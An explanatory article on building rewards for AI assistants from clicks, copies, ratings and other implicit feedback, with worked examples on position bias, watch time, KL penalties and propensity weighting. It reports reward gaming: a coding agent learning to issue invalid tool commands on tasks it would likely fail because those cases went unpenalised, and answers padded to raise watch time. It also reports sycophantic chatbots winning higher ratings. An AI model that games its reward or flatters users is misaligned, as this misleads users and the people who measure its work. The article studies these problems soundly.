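# Reward design for assistants that learn from clicks and other implicit user feedback

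## From user behaviour to a reward

Designing a reward for an assistant that learns from implicit user feedback means deciding which user actions should count as success and how much each should count. The assistant may complete code, answer questions in a chat window or write the summary above a page of search results. Its users click, copy, delete, rephrase and leave for their own reasons. The company that runs the assistant records this behaviour, converts it into numerical scores and trains the model to produce more of the kinds of output that scored highly.

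The better-known way to train a language model on human judgement is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Paid annotators compare or grade answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and the language model then trains to score well with that second model. Annotators are expensive and may not want what the product's users want, whereas behaviour logs are cheap and come from real use. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of clicks in search and recommendation back to around 2000. It notes that many chat assistants get almost no clicks, which is one reason implicit feedback came late to them.

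The latent preference is whether an output really served the user, which logs don't record. The company instead uses a proxy reward, a number computed from the user's behaviour. The results of training depend on how closely the two agree.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a programmer has half a function on the screen, which is the situation x. The assistant is a policy π, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in each situation. It produces one output a, such as a suggested next line. The programmer might press Tab to accept it, keep typing, or accept it and then delete half of it. The designer's scoring rule converts this reaction into a proxy reward R, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make well-rewarded outputs more probable. The process then repeats with the next situation.

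*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes this process for Composer, the coding agent in the code editor Cursor. The company collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) from users' interactions with the current version, derives rewards from them, updates the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions and releases it. Each cycle takes about five hours.

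The simplest mathematical model of such a loop is the contextual bandit. Each round has one situation, one output and one reward, and the choice of output has no effect on the next round. The learner sees the reward only for the output it showed. It doesn't find out whether the programmer would have accepted a different line of code, so it has to vary its outputs a little to learn about the alternatives. The model fits single code suggestions fairly well, but it simplifies conversations, where each reply shapes the next message.

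Policy gradient methods are a common way to do the updating. If J is the average reward of the policy and θ stands for its weights, then

∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, a) · ∇ log π(a | x) ].

An engineer can estimate the right-hand side by sampling an output and looking up its reward. The engineer then shifts the weights to make that output more likely if the reward was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the size of the reward. Averaged over many samples, these shifts point in the direction that raises J.

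The average in that formula is taken over outputs of the current policy, so logs collected before an update no longer come from the right model. This is why on-policy data, meaning user behaviour recorded in response to the model being trained, is valuable. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab, its suggestion model, and gather data for the next step. Tab receives over 400 million requests a day.

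### Implicit, explicit, and the thumbs in between

Implicit feedback is something users do for their own purposes, such as clicking, copying or backspacing, that a system uses as a sign of satisfaction. Explicit feedback is a judgement users give on request, such as a star rating or a choice between two answers.

Papers disagree on whether thumbs and hearts are explicit or implicit feedback. *Mining Implicit Relevance Feedback from User Behavior for Web Question Answering* (2020) follows the older search tradition and treats up-vote and down-vote buttons as explicit, because pressing them takes extra effort. Chang and colleagues agree, as do Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) in *Reading Between the Lines*, a study of a coding assistant inside Google. But Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, call the heart reactions on Meta's chatbot implicit, and Wang,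 Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, list likes beside copies and shares.

The authors probably disagree because they compare thumbs ratings with different things. A thumbs rating looks like a deliberate message compared with a click, but like something users do in passing compared with the work of a paid annotator who follows a rulebook. It is safest to treat these volunteered reactions as a borderline case and to say each time which signal is meant.

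Implicit feedback is also hard to separate from explicit feedback when users give it deliberately. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 active users of recommendation feeds such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin for *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, and found that some clicked or skipped on purpose to steer the algorithm. The paper calls this intentional implicit feedback. If a user skips a kind of video she enjoys because she wants more variety, the log entry is the same as if she disliked it.

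### What the signals may mean

The same behaviour can mean opposite things in different products. In ordinary web search, spending more than 30 seconds on a clicked page suggests that the page was useful. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an AI overview (a generated summary) appears above the results, a visit of that length can mean either that the overview left the question open or that it was good enough to make the user curious about something further. Users also click less often when there is an overview. In Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, which used browsing data from 900 US adults, 15% of searches without an AI summary led to a click on an ordinary result, compared with 8% of searches with one, according to The Decoder.

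Frequent copying can be a sign of overreliance, even though people rarely copy what they consider useless. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) found that in a trip-planning task, users who relied too heavily on the model copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. More careful users did so one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted.

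Whether a suggestion is accepted depends a good deal on the user. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, analysed about 66,000 logged suggestions at a large technology company. The developer's past acceptance rate separated accepted from rejected suggestions, while the suggestion's length and its similarity to the surrounding code did not.

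In chat, implicit feedback appears mostly in the user's next message. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT, into requests, renewed attempts and praise. Some interfaces also ask for feedback directly. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) document in *Constraining Participation* that ChatGPT in 2023 asked users who had regenerated an answer whether the new one was better, worse or the same.

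| Signal | What it may mean | How often it occurs | How late it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Interest; a misleading headline; a question the answer left open | On an ordinary result in 8% of Google searches with an AI summary, on a link inside the summary in 1% (The Decoder) | Seconds |
| Copy | Useful text; uncritical uptake | Often in factual questions, rarely in open-ended chat (Wang and colleagues) | Seconds to minutes |
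| Time spent | Interest; confusion; slow reading | Measurable for every output on screen | When the user moves on |
| Accepted suggestion | A good suggestion; a habit of accepting | About 30% of the Copilot suggestions in a study that Jiang and colleagues cite | Seconds |
| Backspace | A wrong word; a change of plan | Varies with the interface and the typist | Seconds |
| Edit kept | Code that works; code nobody has looked at since | Checkable for every accepted edit | Minutes to days |
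| Rephrased request | A poor answer; a vague first request; a new idea | 26.5% of WildChat messages refine a request or add feedback, 4.8% repeat it unchanged (Jin and colleagues) | Next message |
| Regenerated answer | A poor answer; a wish to compare | Only where the interface offers it | Once the user has read the answer |
| Reaction (thumb, heart) | Strong approval or annoyance; a friendly goodbye | Thumbs on 0.6% of turns at Google (Nam and colleagues); hearts on about 0.1% of messages at Meta (Han and colleagues) | Usually soon after the reply |
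| Return next day | Satisfaction; habit; no alternative | Observable for every identifiable user | A day or more |

Explicit ratings are rare and come from an unrepresentative group of users. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026), 5,000 rated conversations with a task assistant averaged 3.44 out of 5, but the individual ratings clustered at 1 and 5. People mostly rate when they are delighted or annoyed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives the same warning about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Anthropic's Claude.

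Delay is a separate problem. A return visit is close to what a company cares about, but the company can't tell from it which reply brought the user back, and Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals are hard to model. The signal also arrives too late for a fast loop, since a model that changes every five hours will have gone through four or five versions before the first next-day return.

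### Three decisions

The designer first has to decide which events to score and what reward each one gets. Han and colleagues look for a signal that is plentiful, correlates with long-term satisfaction and is unambiguously positive or negative, though they admit that the search often begins with "vibes". The rewards then determine how the assistant behaves. In the simplified scheme that Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain use to explain Tab, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, which is positive exactly when p exceeds 0.25. More generally, with a reward of g for acceptance and a penalty of c for rejection, the average reward for showing a suggestion is positive whenever p > c/(g + c). If c is zero, this threshold is also zero, and the assistant earns the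 most by interrupting constantly.

Other scales are based on judgement alone. *TRACE* (2026), a system that picks out failed conversations for diagnosis, gives a weight of 1.0 to signals treated as certain, such as a thumbs-down, and 0.8 or 0.5 to those inferred from wording. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which trains a small language model on user reactions, scores an attempt 100, 80, 20 or 0. An "acceptable" attempt gets 80 and one that "needs adjusting" gets 20, but this fourfold difference is not derived from the data.

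Silence is the most common user reaction, and some systems count it as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion plugin that reports a refusal if the user has not pressed Tab within ten seconds. *Learning through Discernment* instead marks silence as unclear and gives it no score. But leaving cases out can also teach the model bad behaviour. Composer's trainers at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, and the model learned to issue such commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because they were never penalised.

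Silence matters just as much when the designer trains a reward model, a separate model that predicts the proxy reward for a given situation and output. The simplest version is a yes/no classifier that receives the conversation and the reply and outputs a probability q that the user will, say, copy the reply. Training minimises −log q for replies that users copied and −log(1 − q) for all others, so a reply counts as a negative example even if the user was satisfied but had no reason to copy it. The designer can then train the policy on new outputs, with q as the reward, before any user has seen them.

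Wang, Yang and colleagues model copying as Y = L × T, where L is 1 if the user is satisfied and T is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that satisfaction. A copy (Y = 1) requires both. The probability that T is 1 is the action propensity. Suppose that 50 of 100 users are satisfied and one in ten of the satisfied users copies the response. The log then shows 5 users who copied and 95 who did not, although 45 of those who did not were satisfied. A classifier that treats not copying as dissatisfaction mislabels nearly half of the 95. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that users of generative search may leave precisely because they have their answer, so inaction may even indicate satisfaction.

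The last decision is where the learner starts. A policy that begins with random text would almost never produce anything worth accepting, and real people would have to put up with it meanwhile. So designers usually start from an existing model or interface, the prior policy π₀, and often add a KL penalty to keep the new policy near it. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, after the two statisticians who defined the measure.) Training then maximises

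E[R] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL term is the average of log(π/π₀) over the new policy's outputs. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The best policy under this objective has a simple form: π(a | x) is proportional to π₀(a | x) · exp(R/β). A large β keeps the assistant close to what it was, while a small one lets the reward take over. In either case an output to which the prior policy gives no probability stays out of reach.

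Before a general release, companies usually run an A/B test, in which they assign users at random to the old or the new version and compare what the two groups do. Randomisation makes the comparison fair because the groups differ beforehand only by chance. GitHub's *The road to better completions* says the company ships a new Copilot model only when improvements are statistically significant under real workloads. The designer still chooses what counts as an improvement, and often chooses the same proxy the model was trained on.

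### A click reward and a satisfaction reward

Suppose an assistant can give one of two replies, each with a link. Of every 100 people who see reply A, 12 click, and 30% of those who click are satisfied with what they find. Of every 100 who see reply B, 8 click, and 80% of them are satisfied.

| Per 100 viewers | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 12 | 8 |
| Satisfied clickers | 3.6 | 6.4 |

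A reward of 1 per click favours A, while a reward of 1 per satisfied clicker favours B. This is a simple example of the clickbait problem. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* adds that older adults click on clickbait more often, so a system that maximises clicks will serve them more of it.

A KL penalty makes this mistake smaller but does not reverse it, because any shift toward A still raises clicks and lowers the number of satisfied clickers. If the prior policy shows each reply half the time, there are 10 clicks and 5 satisfied clickers per 100 viewers. With the click reward and β = 0.1, the formula above moves the share of A to about 60%, which raises clicks to 10.4 and lowers satisfied clickers to 4.7. With β = 0.01, the share of A reaches 98%, with 11.9 clicks and fewer than 3.7 satisfied clickers.

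The click log contains only the first row of the table. Filling in the second requires asking users, as Wang, Shi and colleagues did with a pop-up questionnaire that collected satisfaction scores for 6,589 searches. The example also leaves out everyone who did not click. If reply A itself contained enough of the answer to satisfy three more non-clicking readers per hundred than B did, A would be better overall. An A/B test that counted clicks would show 50% more clicks for A whether or not it was the better reply.

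## What clicks and approval measure: experiments with people

To find out whether clicks track satisfaction, researchers need a second measurement to compare with the click log. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) recorded where people looked during web searches and asked independent judges which results were better. In the first phase, 34 Cornell undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions. Half of the questions asked for a particular page, such as the home page of Michael Jordan the statistician, and half asked for a fact, such as the location of New York's tallest mountain. The eye tracker produced usable data for 29 of the students.

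These students looked at the first and second results about equally often but clicked on the first far more. That might only mean Google had put the better result on top, so the researchers recruited 22 more students and passed Google's pages through a server that could rearrange the results. One group saw the original order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole list (usually ten results) in reverse. Nobody noticed the changes. Judges who had not taken part in the searches ranked the results by how promising their titles and snippets looked.

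The table counts the cases in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results and the judges had a preference between them.

| Order shown | Better result, according to the judges | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | First | 19 | 1 |
| Original | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

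The students chose the better result nearly every time when it was listed first, but more often than not they chose the worse result when the better one was listed second. This is position bias, the tendency to look at and click on what comes first. Since they had usually looked at both results, the researchers suspect that the students trusted Google's ranking.

Quality still mattered, because when the list was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03 and clicks per query fell from 0.80 to 0.64. But the students also settled for worse results. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (2007), a fuller analysis by the same group, reports that the clicked results had an average rank of 2.10 in the judges' ordering under the normal list and 2.45 under the reversed one, where 1 is the best. People pick the best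 of what they see, so a reward of 1 per click can't distinguish a mediocre result chosen from a poor list from a good result chosen from a good list.

### Clicks as comparisons

The researchers' solution was to treat a click as a comparison between results. Suppose a user clicks on results 1, 3 and 5. She probably saw result 2 on her way down the list and skipped it, so result 3 probably looked better to her than result 2. By the same reasoning, result 5 probably looked better than results 2 and 4. The click on result 1 provides no comparison, because there was no result above it to skip.

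Joachims and colleagues draw on the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what people value from what they choose among the available options. They tested several rules for inferring preferences from clicks against the preferences of human judges. Guessing would be right half the time, and two judges agreed with each other in 89.5% of cases in the first phase.

| Rule | Agreement with judges, first phase | Agreement with judges, reversed list |
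|---|---|---|
| A clicked result beats the skipped ones above it | 80.8% | 83.0% |
| The last clicked result beats the skipped ones above it | 83.1% | 84.6% |
| A later click beats an earlier click | 67.2% | 28.6% |
| A clicked result beats the unclicked one just below it | 84.1% | 70.0% |

The last rule appears the most accurate in the first phase, but much of that accuracy comes from Google's ranking. The rule would be 62.4% accurate even if users always clicked the top result regardless of relevance. The rule about skipped results is less vulnerable to this problem because it applies only when a user has gone against the displayed order.

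A reward model can learn from such pairs directly. If it gives result 3 the score r₃ and result 2 the score r₂, training minimises −log σ(r₃ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because only the difference between the scores matters, if a weak list makes every result look better than it is by the same amount, that amount cancels. Position bias doesn't cancel this way, but engineers have statistical corrections for it.

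Queries that drew no click, about 40% of those in the second phase, could also be informative. When the student then reworded the query and clicked on a result, the researchers inferred that this result was better than the top two from the earlier query. Judges who read the full pages agreed with this inference 84.5% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with one another (86.4%). This is encouraging for using rephrased chatbot requests as a signal, but the researchers knew which queries belonged to the same question, and chat logs have no such labels.

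A larger obstacle to applying the method to chat assistants is that they usually give one reply, not the ten options of a search page, so the user has nothing to skip. A comparison is possible only if the user regenerates the answer or the interface offers two.

The study was also small, with usable eye-tracking data from only five or six students per condition in the second phase. All the students were young, practised searchers using the same search engine. Other people judged relevance, so 80% agreement with their judgments does not mean that the students were satisfied with 80% of what they clicked on.

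### From clicks to time spent

Users decide whether to click from a title and a snippet, before they have seen the content. In search, this seems to reduce accuracy only a little. Agreement for the main rule fell from 83.1% when the judges saw only the snippets to 78.2% when they read the pages. The problem appears much worse in recommender systems. Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues write in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* that in laboratory studies of news reading and of Spotify listening sessions, users disliked half of the content they had clicked on.

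The listening figure comes from *Leveraging Post-Click Feedback for Content Recommendations* (Wen, Yang and Estrin, 2019), which makes a more modest claim. Wen, Yang and Estrin analysed existing records of music and short-video use, rather than running a laboratory experiment, and found that a skip followed more than half of the clicks. A skip is itself implicit feedback and need not mean dislike, so the records can fairly be read as showing that half of clicks lead to something the user abandons, but not that the user dislikes it. The news figure comes from a 2018 study by Lu, Zhang and Ma of how readers' preferences change between the click and the end of the article.

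Nor does the figure contradict the search experiments. A click can correctly identify the better of two songs when the listener wants neither.

The obvious improvement is to measure what people do after the click, and the simplest measure is time. Early evidence on reading time was mixed. As Joachims and colleagues recount, studies of news reading found that people spent longer on stories that interested them, whereas Kelly and Belkin (2004) found that in search tasks the time depended so much on the person and the task that it did not indicate relevance. Maghakian and colleagues point out that the usual 30-second threshold doesn't suit every page, because the right threshold varies with the page's topic, readability and length.

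YouTube made the best-known switch in 2012, when it began to rank videos by watch time instead of views. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) describe a later version in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. A classifier learns to predict whether a viewer will click on a displayed video, but each click carries a weight equal to the time watched, while each display without a click has a weight of 1. If YouTube displays a video N times and k viewers click and watch for T₁, …, Tₖ, the classifier learns the odds

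(T₁ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k).

When clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, and the odds are roughly the average watch time per display. A video with a misleading thumbnail now gets very little credit if viewers abandon it after five seconds. Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in a 2021 post that views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube started using watch time in its recommendations.

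But watch time also rewards length and delay. Two videos about fixing a tap might each attract 10 clicks per 100 displays. One shows the repair in three minutes. The other doesn't get to it until the eighth minute, and its viewers stay until then. Per 100 displays, the first gets 30 minutes of watch time and the second gets 80, although both show the same repair. An assistant with this reward could raise its score by padding its answers or ending each one with a question. Goodrow writes that YouTube later added viewer surveys because viewers did not value all watch time equally.

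### When people act against their own judgement

Comparisons between results correct for position in the ranking, and watch time corrects for items that don't deliver what they promise. Both methods still assume that people choose what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops this assumption. Its model divides the user into two systems familiar from psychology. System 1 is impulsive and takes the next item if it is tempting, while System 2 weighs whether the item is worth the time. Only System 2's valuation counts as the user's benefit, but the platform observes behavior that the two systems produce together.

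A simplified version shows the consequence. In each session a feed offers n items that are worth seeing. Each gives the user a value v and costs c, the value of whatever else he could have done with the time. Once the good items have run out, System 2 would stop. System 1 instead goes on to another item with probability p, then to another with probability p again, which adds p/(1 − p) worthless items on average. Engagement E, measured in items viewed, and benefit B are then

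E = n + p/(1 − p) and B = n(v − c) − c · p/(1 − p).

Take v = 3 and c = 1.

| Version of the feed | n | p | Engagement E | Benefit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| More good items | 18 | 0.5 | 19 | 35 |
| More tempting items | 10 | 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
| Very tempting items | 10 | 0.96 | 34 | −4 |

The second and third versions have the same engagement, but one nearly doubles the user's benefit and the other cuts it by more than 40%. An A/B test that measured average session length would show no difference between them, and the fourth version would score higher than both. In the full model, System 2 also decides whether to open the app, so a platform that tempts the user too much can lose them altogether, possibly long after the test has ended.

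The model shows that this is possible, but it doesn't estimate p for any real product, and System 1 may have little influence on how people use a service to get a task done. The model implies that a company can't distinguish the second version from the third by collecting more engagement data of the same kind. It needs evidence about what people think of their use on reflection.

### Approval of flattering answers

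Ratings might provide that evidence, since rating an answer takes a moment's thought. Experiments on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to excessively agree with or flatter its user, test whether such brief thought is enough to provide it.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by showing that sycophancy is common. Across 11 models, the AI endorsed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. The Decoder highlights a case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted answer on Reddit explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

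The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's conduct. One also varied the tone of the reply, and the other varied whether participants believed a human or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. All the differences below are between the flattering and critical conditions, and the ratings are on a seven-point scale.

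| Measure | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Own conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 points | +0.90 points | +0.46 points |
| Stated likelihood of returning | +0.83 points | +0.96 points | +0.61 points |

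Participants therefore gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. Many described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair". In their letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

Training can magnify even a half-point difference on a seven-point scale. Suppose a company uses the rating as its reward, flattering and critical replies are equally likely under the prior policy, and flattering ones score 0.46 points higher. By the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the share of flattering replies rises to 61% with β = 1 and to 91% with β = 0.2.

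It is less certain how far people preferred flattery itself, because the alternative was harsh. According to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, whatever the user had done, one chatbot in the live chat was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the reverse. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have marked the critical chatbot down because its criticism was unfair. This objection is weaker for the imagined disputes, where outside opinion agreed with the criticism and the gap in ratings was larger. None of the experiments had a neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

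*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) comes closer to the choice a company faces. Participants talked to an unmodified chatbot, one of two sycophantic versions (soft and hard), or an "objective" version. On five-point scales, the unmodified chatbot averaged 4.41 for satisfaction and 4.26 for trust, the highest of the four, while the objective version averaged 3.76 and 3.73. So adding flattery did not raise these ratings, but removing it lowered them. The unmodified chatbot was already quite sycophantic on the paper's benchmarks, which may explain both results.

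In the same experiment, people averaged 3.57 exchanges with the objective chatbot, 3.38 with the unmodified one and 3.28 with the most sycophantic. A reward based on ratings would have penalised the objective version, but one based on conversation length would have scored all three almost equally. Approval and engagement are different proxies, so evidence that flattery raises one does not show that it raises the other.

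Ratings also depend on what the company asks. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), when people answered direct questions about flattery and uncritical agreement, their scores for highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations. People can evidently notice flattery when asked about it. A general quality rating combines the effect of flattery with everything else that affects people's judgment, including who they think wrote the reply. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues that varied the source, participants rated the same replies 0.64 points higher when they believed that a human had written them.

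### From the laboratory to daily use

Because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random, these experiments can show that order changes clicks and that flattery changes ratings. Researchers can rarely draw that conclusion from a product's logs, since people who like flattery may also choose different chatbots and ask different questions.

These experiments leave the size of the effects in daily life uncertain. The students searched for facts that somebody else wanted to know, so they had little reason to mind a poor answer. Cheng and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to return, but did not measure whether they did. They also fixed the length of the live chat at eight turns, so the experiment could not show whether people would stay too long, which is the behaviour that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan worry about. Cheng and colleagues used the November 2024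 version of GPT-4o, which predates the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for excessive flattery.

Longer studies avoid some of these limits but have others. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions in three weeks and reports the effect in its title. But participants earned a bonus for completing every session, so we can't tell from their attendance whether they would have returned unpaid.

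*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues. The kind of chatbot use that the researchers assigned had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. In either case, a reward for frequent return would have given the highest scores to conversations with these lonelier, more dependent users.

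## Correcting for what users did not see or did not answer

A learner that treats every missing click or copy as a rejection will underrate whatever users rarely see or rarely respond to. Search researchers correct for rarely seen results by estimating how often users look at each position on the page and giving extra weight to clicks in positions that few users look at. ImplicitRM, which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, applies a similar idea to chat. But the search correction requires data on the same result in different positions, and a single chat reply has no position that can vary.

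### Weighting clicks by attention

The usual starting point is the position-based click model. A user clicks on a result if she looks at it and finds it relevant, and whether she looks depends only on its rank:

P(click) = P(looked at, given rank) × P(relevant).

The model is old and crude, but Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) write in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* that it remains relevant because it is simple and effective.

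Let pₖ be the probability that a user looks at rank k. A click log doesn't contain pₖ, but an experiment can measure how it changes from rank to rank. Suppose a search engine shows the same document for the same query at rank 1 to half of the users, chosen at random, and at rank 3 to the other half. The document is clicked by 40% of users at rank 1 and 20% at rank 3. If R is the document's relevance, then p₁ · R = 0.4 and p₃ · R = 0.2. Dividing the second equation by the first cancels R and gives p₃/p₁ = 0.5, so users look at rank 3 half as often as at rank 1.

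Inverse propensity weighting uses these probabilities to correct the clicks. Each click at rank k counts 1/pₖ times. If r is 1 when a result is relevant to the user and 0 when it isn't, the result draws a click with probability pₖ · r, and its average weighted click is

pₖ · r · (1/pₖ) = r.

The result no longer depends on rank. In the example, a click at rank 3 counts twice as much as one at rank 1. The table adds two more documents, B and C, which the engine always shows in the same place.

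| Document | Rank | Clicks per 1,000 displays | Weight | Corrected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 400 | 1 | 400 |
| A | 3 | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| B | 3 | 150 | 2 | 300 |
| C | 1 | 240 | 1 | 240 |

C scores higher than B on raw clicks but lower on corrected clicks. The experiment gives only the ratio between how often users look at each rank. If users look at the first result 80% of the time rather than always, every corrected number rises by a quarter, but the order of the documents stays the same.

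*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) develops this method for training a ranker. It proves that, with enough data, weighted clicks lead to the same ranker as complete relevance judgements would, provided that the click model is right and every relevant result has some chance of being seen. Random misclicks don't change this result, as long as users click on relevant results more often than on irrelevant ones and the error rate doesn't depend on rank. The eye-tracking experiments described earlier cast some doubt on that last condition, because the students seemed to trust whatever Google had put first.

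One advantage of the method is that it sums only over clicks, so the designer has to interpret a missing click only if they want to penalise unclicked results. If the reward is −1 for an unclicked result and 0 for a clicked one, a relevant result that half of users see, and that all of those users click, averages −0.5 although it should get 0. *Reinforcement Online Learning to Rank with Unbiased Reward Shaping* (Zhuang, Qiao and Zuccon, 2022) removes this error by keeping the −1 penalty and giving each click a reward of (1 − pₖ)/pₖ, where pₖ is the probability that a user sees the result at rank k. With pₖ = 0.5, the reward for a click is 1, and the relevant result averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. An irrelevant result that nobody clicks still gets −1.

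Both corrections add noise. If only one user in ten looks at a result, a single click on it gets a reward of 9, so one accidental click can distort the training. In simulations with a related reward that scores only clicks, Zhuang and colleagues found that the correction made the variance of the policy gradient almost ten times larger. Engineers therefore often set a minimum value for pₖ, which limits the weight of any one click but introduces some bias. Joachims and colleagues found in simulations that overestimating users' attention to the lower ranks did little damage, whereas underestimating it could do a lot.

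### The correction on real search logs

Joachims and colleagues also tried the method on a live search engine for scientific articles. For seven days they swapped the top result with one from a random position among the first 21, and estimated from the clicks how attention fell with rank. The lowest estimate was about 0.12 of the attention at rank 1, so a click at that position counted about eight times as much as a click at rank 1. They then trained one ranker on 21 days of corrected clicks and another on the same clicks without correction. For each query, they merged the two rankings into a single list and recorded which ranker's results drew more clicks. The corrected ranker won 95 times, lost 60 and tied 102.

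A much larger test used data from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The dataset contains 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and expert relevance ratings for 397,572 query-document pairs. Zou and colleagues, who released it, found that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that comparison. A random ordering of the test documents scored higher than any of the models compared, more than 20% of the dataset was placeholder entries, and the original test of inverse propensity weighting took its attention values from a software library rather than Baidu's log.

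Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, estimated attention from the log, tuned every method and trained on about 1.8 million sessions. They scored the rankings on 6,985 queries with discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds the expert ratings of the first ten results and gives lower ranks less weight. The table shows the results for models that used features from the researchers' own language model and for two simple baselines. Prediction error is available only for methods that output a click probability.

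| Method | DCG (higher is better) | Click prediction error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.69 | 0.944 |
| Raw clicks, results scored one at a time | 7.55 | 0.221 |
| The same with inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 | 0.214 |
| The same with relevance and attention learned together (RegressionEM) | 7.66 | 0.215 |
| Raw clicks, results compared as a list | 7.84 | – |
| The same with inverse propensity weighting | 7.89 | – |
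| Raw clicks, LambdaRank (a training method built for rankings) | 8.23 | – |
| BM25 (a word-matching formula from the 1990s, no clicks) | 9.54 | – |

The corrections made the models better at predicting clicks but hardly changed how experts rated the rankings. Changing the training method, without any correction, helped far more. In whole language models trained on the clicks, inverse propensity weighting lowered DCG from 7.25 to 6.30 for results scored one at a time and from 8.48 to 7.45 for lists. BM25 beat every model trained on clicks, including those that received the BM25 score as an input.

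The data did contain position bias. Several ways of estimating attention gave similar results, with a strong preference for the top of the page. Hager and colleagues consider other explanations, and two seem especially important. One is that the models learned from Baidu's first ten results, while the experts also rated documents drawn from the first thousand candidates, many presumably much less relevant. This may explain why BM25 did so well, since word matching is good at weeding out documents on the wrong subject. It is a weaker explanation for why the corrections failed, because the uncorrected models had the same disadvantage.

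The other explanation is that experts and users want different things. An expert rates a document against a typed query, whereas a user has a particular purpose and may have already done several searches. On this account, the Baidu result is compatible with the live test on scientific articles, where success was measured by users' clicks and the correction helped. At Baidu, it also helped with clicks but not with expert ratings. A correction for position can recover what users would have clicked on if they had seen everything, but neither experiment tested whether those results would have satisfied them.

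Hager and colleagues stress that their findings apply to one dataset and that they corrected only for position. They also suspect that the variation in rank they relied on was not random, because Baidu moved documents based on context that the log doesn't record. If Baidu put a document first mainly for users who were likely to want it, their estimates of attention would partly reflect relevance.

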